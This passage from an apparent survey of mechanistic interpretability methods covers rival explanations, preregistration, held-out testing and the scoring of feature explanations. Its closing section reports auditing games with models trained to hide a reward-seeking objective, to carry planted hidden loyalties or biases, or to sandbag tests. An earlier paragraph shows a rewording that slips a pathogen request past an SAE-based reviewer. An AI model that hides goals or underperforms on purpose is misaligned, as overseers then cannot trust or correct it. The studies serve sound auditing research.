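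### Counting every explanation that fits

In both of these cases, further work narrowed the set of possible explanations, but it may not always do so. Non-identifiability is hard to measure in a large network because nobody can list all the explanations that might fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough for a computer to list all of those explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

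XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These give the same outputs but imply different activity inside the network. When both inputs are 1, a neuron that stands for "A or B" is active, while a neuron that stands for "A without B" is not.

The team tried the two usual strategies for finding a mechanism. The first starts with circuits. They tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. The second strategy starts with algorithms. They took the two algorithms above and looked for places in the network where each could be running, counting a place only if activation patching there always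 changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had only one circuit interpretation. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

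These numbers probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. When the team trained a network to compute up to four logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell. The permutation task has 14,400 inputs and 120 answers, and there the three accounts ended up as parts of a single account. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

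The XOR result also complicates a popular answer to doubts about mechanistic explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish ordinary faithfulness, which concerns only behavior, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations. They argue that an explanation that meets this stricter standard can be more than a just-so story. But many of the XOR explanations also matched the intermediate activations, because the researcher can choose which activations stand for which step. Meeting the standard is stronger evidence for an explanation when something other than the fit limits that choice.

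### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers rarely explain in their interpretability papers why their evidence should favor one mechanism over another. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support the stated cause. For example, a researcher who patches an activation usually assumes that the patch doesn't switch on another pathway that the model normally leaves unused. A large patching effect doesn't test this assumption, since the effect could have come through that pathway.

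Lin and Liu picked ten well-known papers of different kinds, and one person coded each on four questions:

| Question | Result for the 10 papers | Agreement between two coders on 30 papers (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| How does the abstract present its causal claim? | 8 imply one, 2 state one without giving its basis | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
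| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no | 0.52 |
| Does it use a score such as faithfulness in place of such assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 0.43 |

The right-hand column comes from a larger audit of 30 papers. The audit's coders agreed only moderately on most questions and poorly on whether papers stated their assumptions. On the last question, either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers relied on a score, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

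A more serious weakness of the larger audit is that the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details. Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract would rarely show whether a paper has one. That finding therefore rests on the ten papers whose main text was searched, and Lin and Liu selected those papers themselves. Some codes are also debatable. The GPT-2 paper on the Mary and John sentences is coded as having no test that could refute it, yet its authors predicted from their circuit that mentioning Mary again would cause errors, and then checked. The code may be meant to cover only tests of the identification assumptions.

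Lin and Liu argue that the coders' disagreement about assumptions strengthens their case because it shows how unclear papers are. That may be true, but they could also have cited close agreement as support, so either result would be weak evidence for their argument.

Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They ask authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, say what finding would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. They concede that authors might fill such a section with boilerplate, but it would still help with the search for rivals, because denying an assumption usually produces one. For example, denying that the patch leaves unused pathways off gives the testable explanation that the effect comes from an unused pathway.

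### Choosing by simplicity or usefulness

One way philosophers of science choose between theories that fit the same data is to compare the theories' other qualities. *Evaluating Explanations* applies this approach to interpretability and lists explanatory virtues that include simplicity, consistency, fruitfulness and unification (bringing separate findings under one account). The point-set account does well by this standard because it joined two bodies of evidence and explained the puzzling frequencies.

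Simplicity is a difficult criterion for choosing between rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different mechanism because it needs one more neuron. Researchers also have to decide how to measure simplicity. The matrix account takes a single line of algebra, while the coset account needs only addition, so each team could fairly call its own account simpler. Compact proofs avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring how much work an explanation saves. Otherwise, a researcher who chooses the criterion after seeing the candidate explanations has one more degree of freedom.

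A more practical reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar exchange in interpretability. Critics argued that a method for finding mechanisms might work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and its defenders replied that the explanations still let them predict and control the model.

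That is a good defense if someone only wants to control the model in conditions they have tested. It is weaker when people rely on the explanation in new conditions, where explanations that agreed before may disagree. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which a safety reviewer reads a model's SAE features. For one request, the strongest features concern growing a pathogen, and the reviewer blocks it. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the reviewer would let the same request through. In their tests on an SAE for GPT-2, the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym had an average overlap of only 0.37, and 0.27 at the worst layer. Some of that change comes from the model itself, since its next word also changed for 21% of such edits. Either way, a label that was useful on the original wording would not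 have helped the reviewer catch the reworded request.

### Finding an experiment on which the rivals disagree

Researchers can look for rivals before a critic does. The following steps use the head that seems to copy names.

1. **Write the mechanism as steps.** Say what each part receives, what it does and what it passes on. Mark any step that only names a result, as "the neurons multiply the matrices" did, because rivals often hide there.
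2. **List at least three rivals.** Useful ones include a broader and a narrower version of the claim, the same algorithm in a different part of the network, and an effect of the intervention itself. Turn each assumption around to find more, and ask a colleague who doubts the claim to add one.
3. **Go back over the existing evidence.** For each result, write down what every rival would have predicted. If they all predicted it, it doesn't help to choose between them, however striking it looks.
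4. **Fill in a table of possible experiments.** Look for rows in which the predictions differ, and start with the one that would rule out the most plausible rival.

| Experiment | Copies names | Copies any noun | Copies only words that appeared once | Any disturbance this large has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the head in new Mary and John sentences | "Mary" falls | "Mary" falls | "Mary" falls | "Mary" falls |
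| Make the head attend to "store" | "store" doesn't rise | "store" rises | "store" rises | No clear prediction |
| Make the head attend to "John" | "John" rises | "John" rises | "John" doesn't rise | No clear prediction |
| Add a random change as large as the head's output | Little change | Little change | Little change | "Mary" falls |

Together, the other three experiments can distinguish between the four explanations, but the one in the top row, which most researchers would run next, can't separate any of them.

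5. **Try the test where the explanation is false.** Wu and colleagues learned how little the coset interventions proved by running them on a network that could not work that way. A researcher can train or build a small network with a known, different mechanism and check that the test rejects the explanation there.
6. **If no experiment separates two rivals, claim only what they share.** They may be one mechanism described in two ways, as the clock and the pizza seem to be, or the available tools may not be able to tell them apart. If the researcher could not control where the head attends, the paper could still say that the head promotes "Mary" in these sentences, and add that it may do the same for other nouns.

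## Writing down predictions before the test

A table of rival predictions helps only if nobody adjusts it after the results arrive. **Preregistration** means recording hypotheses, analyses and criteria for success before seeing the data that will test them, usually in a public, time-stamped document. The researcher then follows the plan and reports any departure from it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the practice in its present form to parapsychology, where Martin Johnson, the editor of a new European journal in the field, introduced it in the mid-1970s to make experiments more rigorous.

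A **Registered Report** adds peer review before the experiment. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing any result if the researcher keeps to the plan. With ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a paper because its prediction failed.

### What an interpretability preregistration has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, how they will handle refused or garbled answers, and the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis passed. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because someone who tested fifteen prompts may have picked the one that gave the expected pattern. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested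 whether a model's estimates shift toward a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

An interpretability study also has to fix the layer, the token positions and the intervention. The invented specimen below concerns one steering direction.

| What to fix | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding this direction makes the model's replies to customer complaints more polite. |
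| History | We tried 3 layers and 4 strengths on 200 practice prompts. The best setting raised the share of polite replies by 24 points. |
| Model | One named checkpoint, with its numerical precision and sampling settings. |
| Data | 600 new prompts from 60 new templates. We have not run the model on any of them. |
| Direction and layer | Average activation at layer 16 on 200 polite practice replies, minus the average on 200 rude ones. We have saved the result and will not recompute it. |
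| Intervention | Add the direction at every token of the reply, at strength 8. The comparison is a random direction of the same length and strength. |
| Metric | Share of replies that a named judge model calls polite, using the attached prompt. |
| Pass mark | At least 10 points more than with the random direction. |
| Failure | Anything less, including a smaller positive effect. |
| No verdict | Telling the model to be polite fails to raise the judge's score by 10 points, so the judge is too insensitive. |
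| Exclusions | None. Incoherent replies count as not polite. |

The researcher can check the pass mark before running anything. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 600 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 214. If roughly half of replies are polite, the difference between the two directions has a standard error of about 4.8 points. A direction with no effect would pass about 2% of the time, and one with a true effect of 20 points about 98% of the time. A direction with a true effect of 10 points would pass only about half the time, so a failure would not show that the direction has no effect.

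Some thresholds set before a test cannot be missed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four thresholds before analyzing a small network trained to match brackets. One compared the network's weights with a specification built from those same weights, so the difference was zero by construction. Two others compared predicted effects with measured ones, but the prediction method was mathematically guaranteed to give the measured value. Only the fourth, on the network's behavior, was a real test within a single network, and the result missed it by a factor of 1.74. McCann points this out, but a reader who saw only "three of four passed" would be misled. Before registering a threshold, a researcher should be able to describe a result that would miss it.

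### Evidence from other fields

In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

We can't attribute the whole difference to registration, because studies weren't randomly assigned to the two formats. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, which people may run because they doubt the original finding. Researchers may also choose the format for risky ideas, since the journal will publish a null result. Still, the 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting or flexible analysis. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting the effects, and psychology studies rarely come close to that.

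In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a prominent 2023 paper that had seemed to provide more direct evidence. Four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and open methods, and they reported that their new findings replicated at a high rate, which they credited to these practices. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although they said in the paper that they had, and they had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction removes a well-known argument that these practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail. It also shows that a statement about preregistration can get through peer review without anyone comparing it with the registered plan.

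### What registration changed in three interpretability studies

In three interpretability papers from 2026, researchers registered their predictions before running their tests. Registration mattered most in the paper whose main hypothesis failed.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model's activations contain information about a path the model is about to reject. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small networks of states, then chose move A or move B. A probe had to use the activations just before the answer to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. The probe scored a point only if it was right in both versions of a matched pair. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines on a test set that Sion would open only once.

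The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, about what guessing would give. Sion had reason to expect a low score, since the probe had scored only 3.0% on development data. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, got 19.5%. For the test, the plan ruled out trying other layers or another kind of probe until the number improved, which would have been the natural reaction.

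Sion then explored the development data and found a version of the probe that got about 69% of pairs right. Without the registered failure, this could easily have become the paper's main result. But only two states were possible at the second step, so a decoder could identify the chosen one and infer the other by elimination. That strategy got 82% of pairs right. In a task redesigned to prevent elimination, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18).

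Despite registration, the original probe was a poor instrument. It could not identify even states that the prompt named explicitly, so its failure is weak evidence about what the model represents. A registered positive control, like the "no verdict" row in the specimen, would have revealed this before Sion used up the test set. Sion included such a control in the redesigned study. The probe failed it at first, scoring 39.9% against a required 80%, and Sion treated that round's result as inconclusive.

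Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how small language models lose a rule they have learned. Partway through training on web text, their model continued "Sue cried because" with "she" and got 94% of such test items right. Later in the same run, it almost always chose "he". They proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough, and they edited the text to test this. Their ledger lists 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 received no verdict. These are some of them:

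| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The rule survives in all runs on children's stories and dies in the full web-text runs | Passed |
| Reversing all the supporting pronouns in the stories destroys the rule | Passed, in 3 of 3 runs |
| Reversing 64.5% of them also destroys it | No verdict, because the edit damaged unrelated skills |
| Adding support to the web text, at the density found in the stories, restores the rule | Failed, in 3 of 3 runs |
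| Adding that support before the rule collapses saves it | Failed, in 3 of 3 runs |
| The rules that collapse have the least support relative to competing evidence | Failed |

The paper's main conclusion is that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but the ledger shows that Li and Sreedhar had predicted restoration would work. Without the ledger, the results could have looked like confirmation of a theory that predicted both the easy destruction and the difficult restoration. With it, readers can see that the difficulty of restoration was a surprise, found with one rule in one small model. In the third row, the edits destroyed the rule in all three runs, but Li and Sreedhar could not count this as a success because they had decided beforehand to void any edit that harmed unrelated skills.

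Some predictions were much safer than others, so the total of 22 passes is not a grade. They correctly predicted that adding support after the collapse would not bring the rule back. Both predictions from their theory of where the boundary lies failed, partly because the registered counting method missed all the girls' names in the web text. A simpler count fits the results, but they adopted it afterward. They plan to test it on a set of trained models whose results they say they have not opened.

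In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases in which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation. In all five models they tested, late layers influenced the sign, and the researchers tried to correct it by subtracting a "minus" direction in those layers. Separately for each model, they fixed the new cases, the layers and six predictions before scoring those cases. Nearly all the predictions had numerical pass marks. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed.

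The researchers' most useful prediction was that steering would fail on Microsoft's Phi-4, changing no more than 10% of the wrong signs. It changed 6 of 145, or 4.1%. They had fixed the layers and strength beforehand, so they could not keep trying settings until one worked. They chose the 10% limit after working with other Phi-4 cases, so the result confirms a pattern on new data more than it supports a prediction from theory.

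The total of 23 includes a steering test on Llama that they added after locking the plan and labeled exploratory. The pass thresholds also differ by model. For determinants, at least 40% of Mistral's errors and 80% of Phi-4's had to be decided late in the network. On the second task, integration by parts, Phi-4 reached 92.2%, short of its 95% threshold, but still counts as a pass under a rule locked for that model. Mistral reached 55.7%, short of its 60% threshold, and counts as a near miss.

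The paper gives conflicting accounts of which layers were locked for Gemma-3-27B. According to one appendix, the team locked layers 55 and 58, later found that 58 and 60 worked better, and accepted four near misses because it would not switch. The main text describes 58 and 60 as the locked layers. It attributes Gemma's one pass, with 18 changed signs, to the locked layers, but another appendix gives the same total for steering at 58 and 60. If 55 and 58 were the locked pair, the main text's Gemma results come from layers chosen with the help of the test cases. Only the locked file can show which pair was registered, but without registration readers would have had no earlier choice to compare with the reported one.

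### How far a reader can verify the timing

All three studies rely mostly on records that their authors kept. Agarwal and colleagues used Git, which stores successive versions of files, as did Li and Sreedhar. Git calculates an identifier for each version from its contents and history, so a reader who has the identifier can detect a later change. The date recorded with each version is weaker evidence, because it comes from the author's computer and can be set to anything. Sion published similar identifiers for the files and kept a log of access to the test set, but describes the seal as a procedural safeguard that an administrator could bypass.

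An outside registry such as OSF or AsPredicted provides a more trustworthy date. Researchers who prefer Git can post the commit's identifier somewhere public that they don't control. Neither method proves that the experiment had not already been run. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, so a dishonest researcher could finish a study and then register it the same day.

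Failed predictions are evidence against backdating, since people who invent predictions after the fact have little reason to invent wrong ones. This is reassuring for Sion, whose main hypothesis failed, and fairly reassuring for Li and Sreedhar. It is less reassuring for Agarwal and colleagues, whose central prediction succeeded and whose failed predictions were mostly close.

### Public forecasts

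A simpler alternative is to publish probabilities without a full analysis plan. In 2023, Alex Turner's group was studying a network that steers a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, and the group wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere. Before releasing the results, the group asked readers for forecasts, including the probability that a linear probe about halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. It also promised to share its results whether or not they were impressive.

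The first phase of experiments was already over, so the public questions could not restrict the group's analysis. The questions did protect readers from hindsight bias, because a reader who had given the result a 20% chance could not later call it obvious. The researchers had the same protection because they had recorded their own predictions during the project.

Outsiders can make forecasts too. In May 2024, the researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would accomplish. When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had accomplished three of the ten things, including everything rated above 50% and nothing rated below. The probabilities added up to 3.74, so by Casper's scoring the paper fell 0.74 short of expectations.

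These forecasts were about what a team would demonstrate, not whether a particular mechanism exists. They also left room for judgment. Casper counted the paper's safety-related features as a proof of concept for a useful task, but not as competitive with other methods. When a reader asked why the paper's steering examples did not count as a practical task, Casper replied that the paper had not compared them with any baseline. Forecasters who score their own predictions also have researcher degrees of freedom, and naming the baseline in the prediction would have removed some of them.

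### Objections and replies

Søgaard and colleagues present the debate over preregistration in language research as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favors it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first worries that preregistration will discourage exploration. One well-known study found that a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, even across scripts, and does so best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how the researchers could have foreseen which comparisons would matter. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not have to be registered. Socart answers that if registration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students toward safe tests of existing ideas, a change Zeny would welcome.

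Interpretability researchers have more reason than most to share Socart's worry, since many of their best findings came from exploring without a plan. The three studies suggest that registered tests and exploration can coexist. Sion's exploration after the failed test takes up more of the paper than the test does, and taught readers more. But the researchers in all three studies chose to register, so their papers can't show what would happen if conferences required registration, which is what Socart fears.

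Another exchange concerns hypotheses that researchers invent after seeing the results. Two hypothetical researchers, Ann and Bob, both expect one training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that another does better and publishes this as if she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds some on which his favorite wins. Socart argues that Ann does less harm than Bob, and that forbidding her approach could push her to act like him. Zeny replies that Ann should simply call her finding exploratory. This seems right, as long as reviewers don't mark her down for it.

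The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can run the experiment before registering their predictions. Clinical trials have to be registered before the first patient receives treatment, but language research has no equally clear deadline. Researchers can look at the data and register only the hypotheses that seem promising. Zeny suggests registering before collecting the data. Socart points out that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few language papers introduce new datasets. This limit matters less to interpretability researchers because they can often write new prompts in an afternoon, but they can also easily test those prompts before registering.

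Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop an analysis on current models, register it along with criteria for eligible future models, and run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They designed this for studies in which a language model labels data. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time.

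A combination counted as a successful hack if it produced a false effect of at least 3 percentage points. Across 20 models, 73.9% of the hacks on the first task and 72.7% on the second failed on the next model released. Thomas and colleagues also registered a test on AsPredicted in March 2026. Seven combinations had worked on the previous model, and six of them failed on the first eligible model released afterward.

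Luck may explain much of the food result. Each run used 100 pairs of days, and if a combination has no effect, about 31% of independent runs of that size will reach 53% by chance. Around 69% of apparent hacks would then disappear in any new test, even one on the same model with different data. The waiting period still has an advantage over new data, because the researcher can't secretly run the test beforehand.

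Interpretability researchers would have to adapt the proposal. They need access to a model's activations, so only models with downloadable weights would qualify. A steering direction from one model generally can't be used in another, so they would have to register a procedure for finding the direction and choosing the layer. If the procedure failed on a later model, the original finding might still be true of the original model. The method therefore suits claims about language models in general. A claim about GPT-2 small alone can't be tested on a later model, so the best substitute is to test it on prompts that someone else writes after the registration date.

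## Testing on held-out data with blinded judges

Registering a prediction does little good if the researcher already knows how the test data will turn out. The test needs data that the researcher hasn't used in any form, and judges who don't know which answer the researcher hopes for.

### Splitting the data

Holding out prompts at random is simple but often a mistake, because the held-out prompts can be near copies of ones the researcher has seen. Suppose a researcher has 600 prompts, 20 from each of 30 templates, and holds out 200 at random. All 30 templates will almost certainly have prompts in both parts. If every template begins like "When Mary and John went to the store", a head that always copies the second word will look in both parts like a head that copies names. Holding out 10 whole templates, preferably written by someone else, makes the test more likely to reveal that a claim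 is false.

What to hold out depends on the claim:

| The claim is about | Hold out | An error that a random split would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One task, in any wording | Whole templates | The head responds to a position in the sentence |
| A property such as politeness, on any subject | Whole topics | The feature responds to customer-service vocabulary |
| Language models in general | Whole models, ideally from another family | The mechanism exists in only one training run |

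Thresholds, labels and anything else the researcher estimates from data must come from the exploration part of the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses one set of articles to write explanations of SAE features and another to test them, and takes the boundaries between weak and strong activations from the first set only. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by sentence, because sentences from one article share names and subjects. Software can reintroduce overlap after a careful split, so checking for duplicates is worthwhile. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reports an overlap between training and test examples in delphi, an open-source library for scoring explanations.

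### After the confirmation set gives a "no"

The researcher should use the confirmation set once, after finalizing the hypothesis, the code and the pass mark. If the hypothesis fails, the set becomes exploration data, because the researcher will shape the next hypothesis to fit the prompts where this one failed.

The researcher should report the failure, study it freely, and test any new hypothesis on new templates. Repeated attempts still need a correction for multiple comparisons, so a researcher who expects to make three could seal three sets at the start and test each at the 1.7% level.

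If a bug made the code read the wrong token position, the experiment never tested the hypothesis. A rerun is fair as long as the researcher would have fixed the bug even if the test had passed. The paper should still report both results, because people look much harder for bugs when a result disappoints them.

### Scoring a written explanation

Researchers have turned held-out testing into a routine score for explanations of single neurons and features. A judge, usually a language model, reads the explanation and predicts how the feature responds to new texts. The score compares the predictions with the real activations. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four current versions:

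| Method | What the judge does | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether each text activates the feature | How well the answers separate active from inactive texts | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation | How well the answers separate correct from incorrect marks | 0.5 |
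| Purity | Rates how well each text fits the explanation | Whether the texts that fit have the strongest activations | Depends on how many texts fit |

Simulation dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the most confident explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each, they checked whether phrases that fit the explanation activated the neuron, and whether phrases that activated the neuron fit the explanation.

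On average, only 64% of the phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not to "Thursday". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, a strict standard, since people may care more about strong activations. But a reader who saw a score above 0.8 would probably have expected far fewer errors.

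The original score missed the errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong. Testing the neuron on phrases chosen to fit the explanation, including some that mention 2001, reveals the error.

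The explanations were even less useful for finding neurons that affect the model's answers. Huang and colleagues ran the model on prompts like "The year after 2023 is", patched in activations from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, and checked whether the answer became 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so influential neurons did exist.

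These results are dated because they concern GPT-4's early explanations of single neurons. Newer tests use more varied texts. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to 50 texts that activated it, drawn from across the activation range, 50 random texts that did not, and up to 50 harder texts that activated a similar feature instead. Two language models wrote explanations, and each judged the other's. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) froze the explanations before scoring and averaged the scores of all 1,000 sampled features, including those whose explanations matched no active text. A separate check on held-out documents hid from the judge which method had produced each feature and how strong its activations were.

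Scores still depend heavily on which texts the researcher draws. In the small model Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues attributed 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the random draw of activating texts, and less than 7% to the type of SAE. Average scores were fairly stable, but for every method except fuzzing, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Researchers who present their ten highest-scoring features should therefore score them again on new texts.

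### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Chen asked whether a judge could score well while ignoring the explanation. The main test used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. When a text activates the feature, Neuronpedia's software marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In inactive texts, it marks random tokens, and it sets their number to the average count of tokens with any activation in the active texts. That number is usually larger, so the inactive texts for GPT-2 small had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9.

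A rule can exploit this by labeling a text "active" unless it has the number of marks that the software gives to inactive texts. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features, the rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.969. The language models given the explanations scored 0.838.

The comparison favors the rule, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive texts. Chen then found a second rule that didn't need this information and scored 0.905. This second rule came from looking at the data, so Chen froze it and preregistered a test on 500 new features. It scored 0.902 on them, against 0.844 for the language models. That is good evidence that the result holds for other features of this SAE. Chen had only 27 stored runs for a second model, Gemma, which was too few to establish the same there.

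The position of the strongest activation was another cue. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 texts are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the active ones have their strongest activation at the ninth token. Ignoring the text and predicting an activation only at that token gives a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

A cue can exist without affecting a judge, so Chen preregistered further tests:

| Question | Result |
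|---|---|
| Do judges accept active texts less often when the middle token is unmarked? | Yes for Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 24 percentage points; not shown for Llama 3.1 70B |
| Do they accept active texts less often when the number of marks matches that of inactive texts? | No for both |
| Do the cropped texts change how features rank? | "Geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown" |
| Does removing the mark cues change the gap between two SAEs? | No for Llama; unresolved for Gemma 3 27B |

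The ranking result is weak reassurance. When Chen deliberately added a position cue to half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. But the cue hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect, and nobody knows whether the test would detect a larger change.

Chen also gave inactive texts the same pattern of marks as active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while Llama's changed by only 0.001. Llama apparently didn't rely on the marks, but the original score could not have shown this. Changing the settings, as van der Ben and colleagues did, doesn't expose such a cue either, because a cue present in every setting adds no variation.

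Chen therefore proposes counting a score as evidence for an explanation only if:

score with the real explanation > best score from rules that ignore it ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

The simple position rules scored about zero on texts cut at random positions. On the same texts, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which belonged to other features. Most of Jev's score therefore depended on the explanation.

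### Explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced another way to score explanations. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for a close match. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers already use the method to audit models before release, and adds training to reduce unsupported claims.

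Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variance, but this numerical comparison doesn't check any claim in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their main findings with other methods. In one case, they changed the model's planned rhyme in an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

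*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares reconstructed activations with mismatched ones to find the chance level, evaluates each claim in an explanation separately, and includes template texts whose correct content is known.

The describing model might also simply paraphrase the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying can't explain this, although guessing from the hints might.

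### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behavior or objective in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in AI training, even when this made its answers worse for users, and to hide that objective. Three of the four investigating teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective with methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Since the successful teams had both weights and data, the comparison can't show how much interpretability contributed.

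Unlike people, AI agents can replay a game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. The team acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative because it had also used this game to develop the agents.

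*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, such as a hidden loyalty to one country's interests. An AI agent had ten guesses per run and succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. With the best extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. SAEs helped little overall, and one steering method lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

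The paper set aside 12 of the models for developing the tools, which is a good way to hold out data, but its published results include those 12. Its main example of SAEs helping is a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where SAEs raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. That model was one of the 12. The same improvement on a model that nobody had used for tuning would be better evidence.

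Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would accuse an innocent one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included innocent models, some with odd but harmless behaviors. A blinded team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified only one correctly and accused all three innocent models. Once it was allowed to train the models, it got two right. Guessing by coin flip would get 2.5 right on average. SAEs and some other methods looked promising after the game, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success after learning the answers is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

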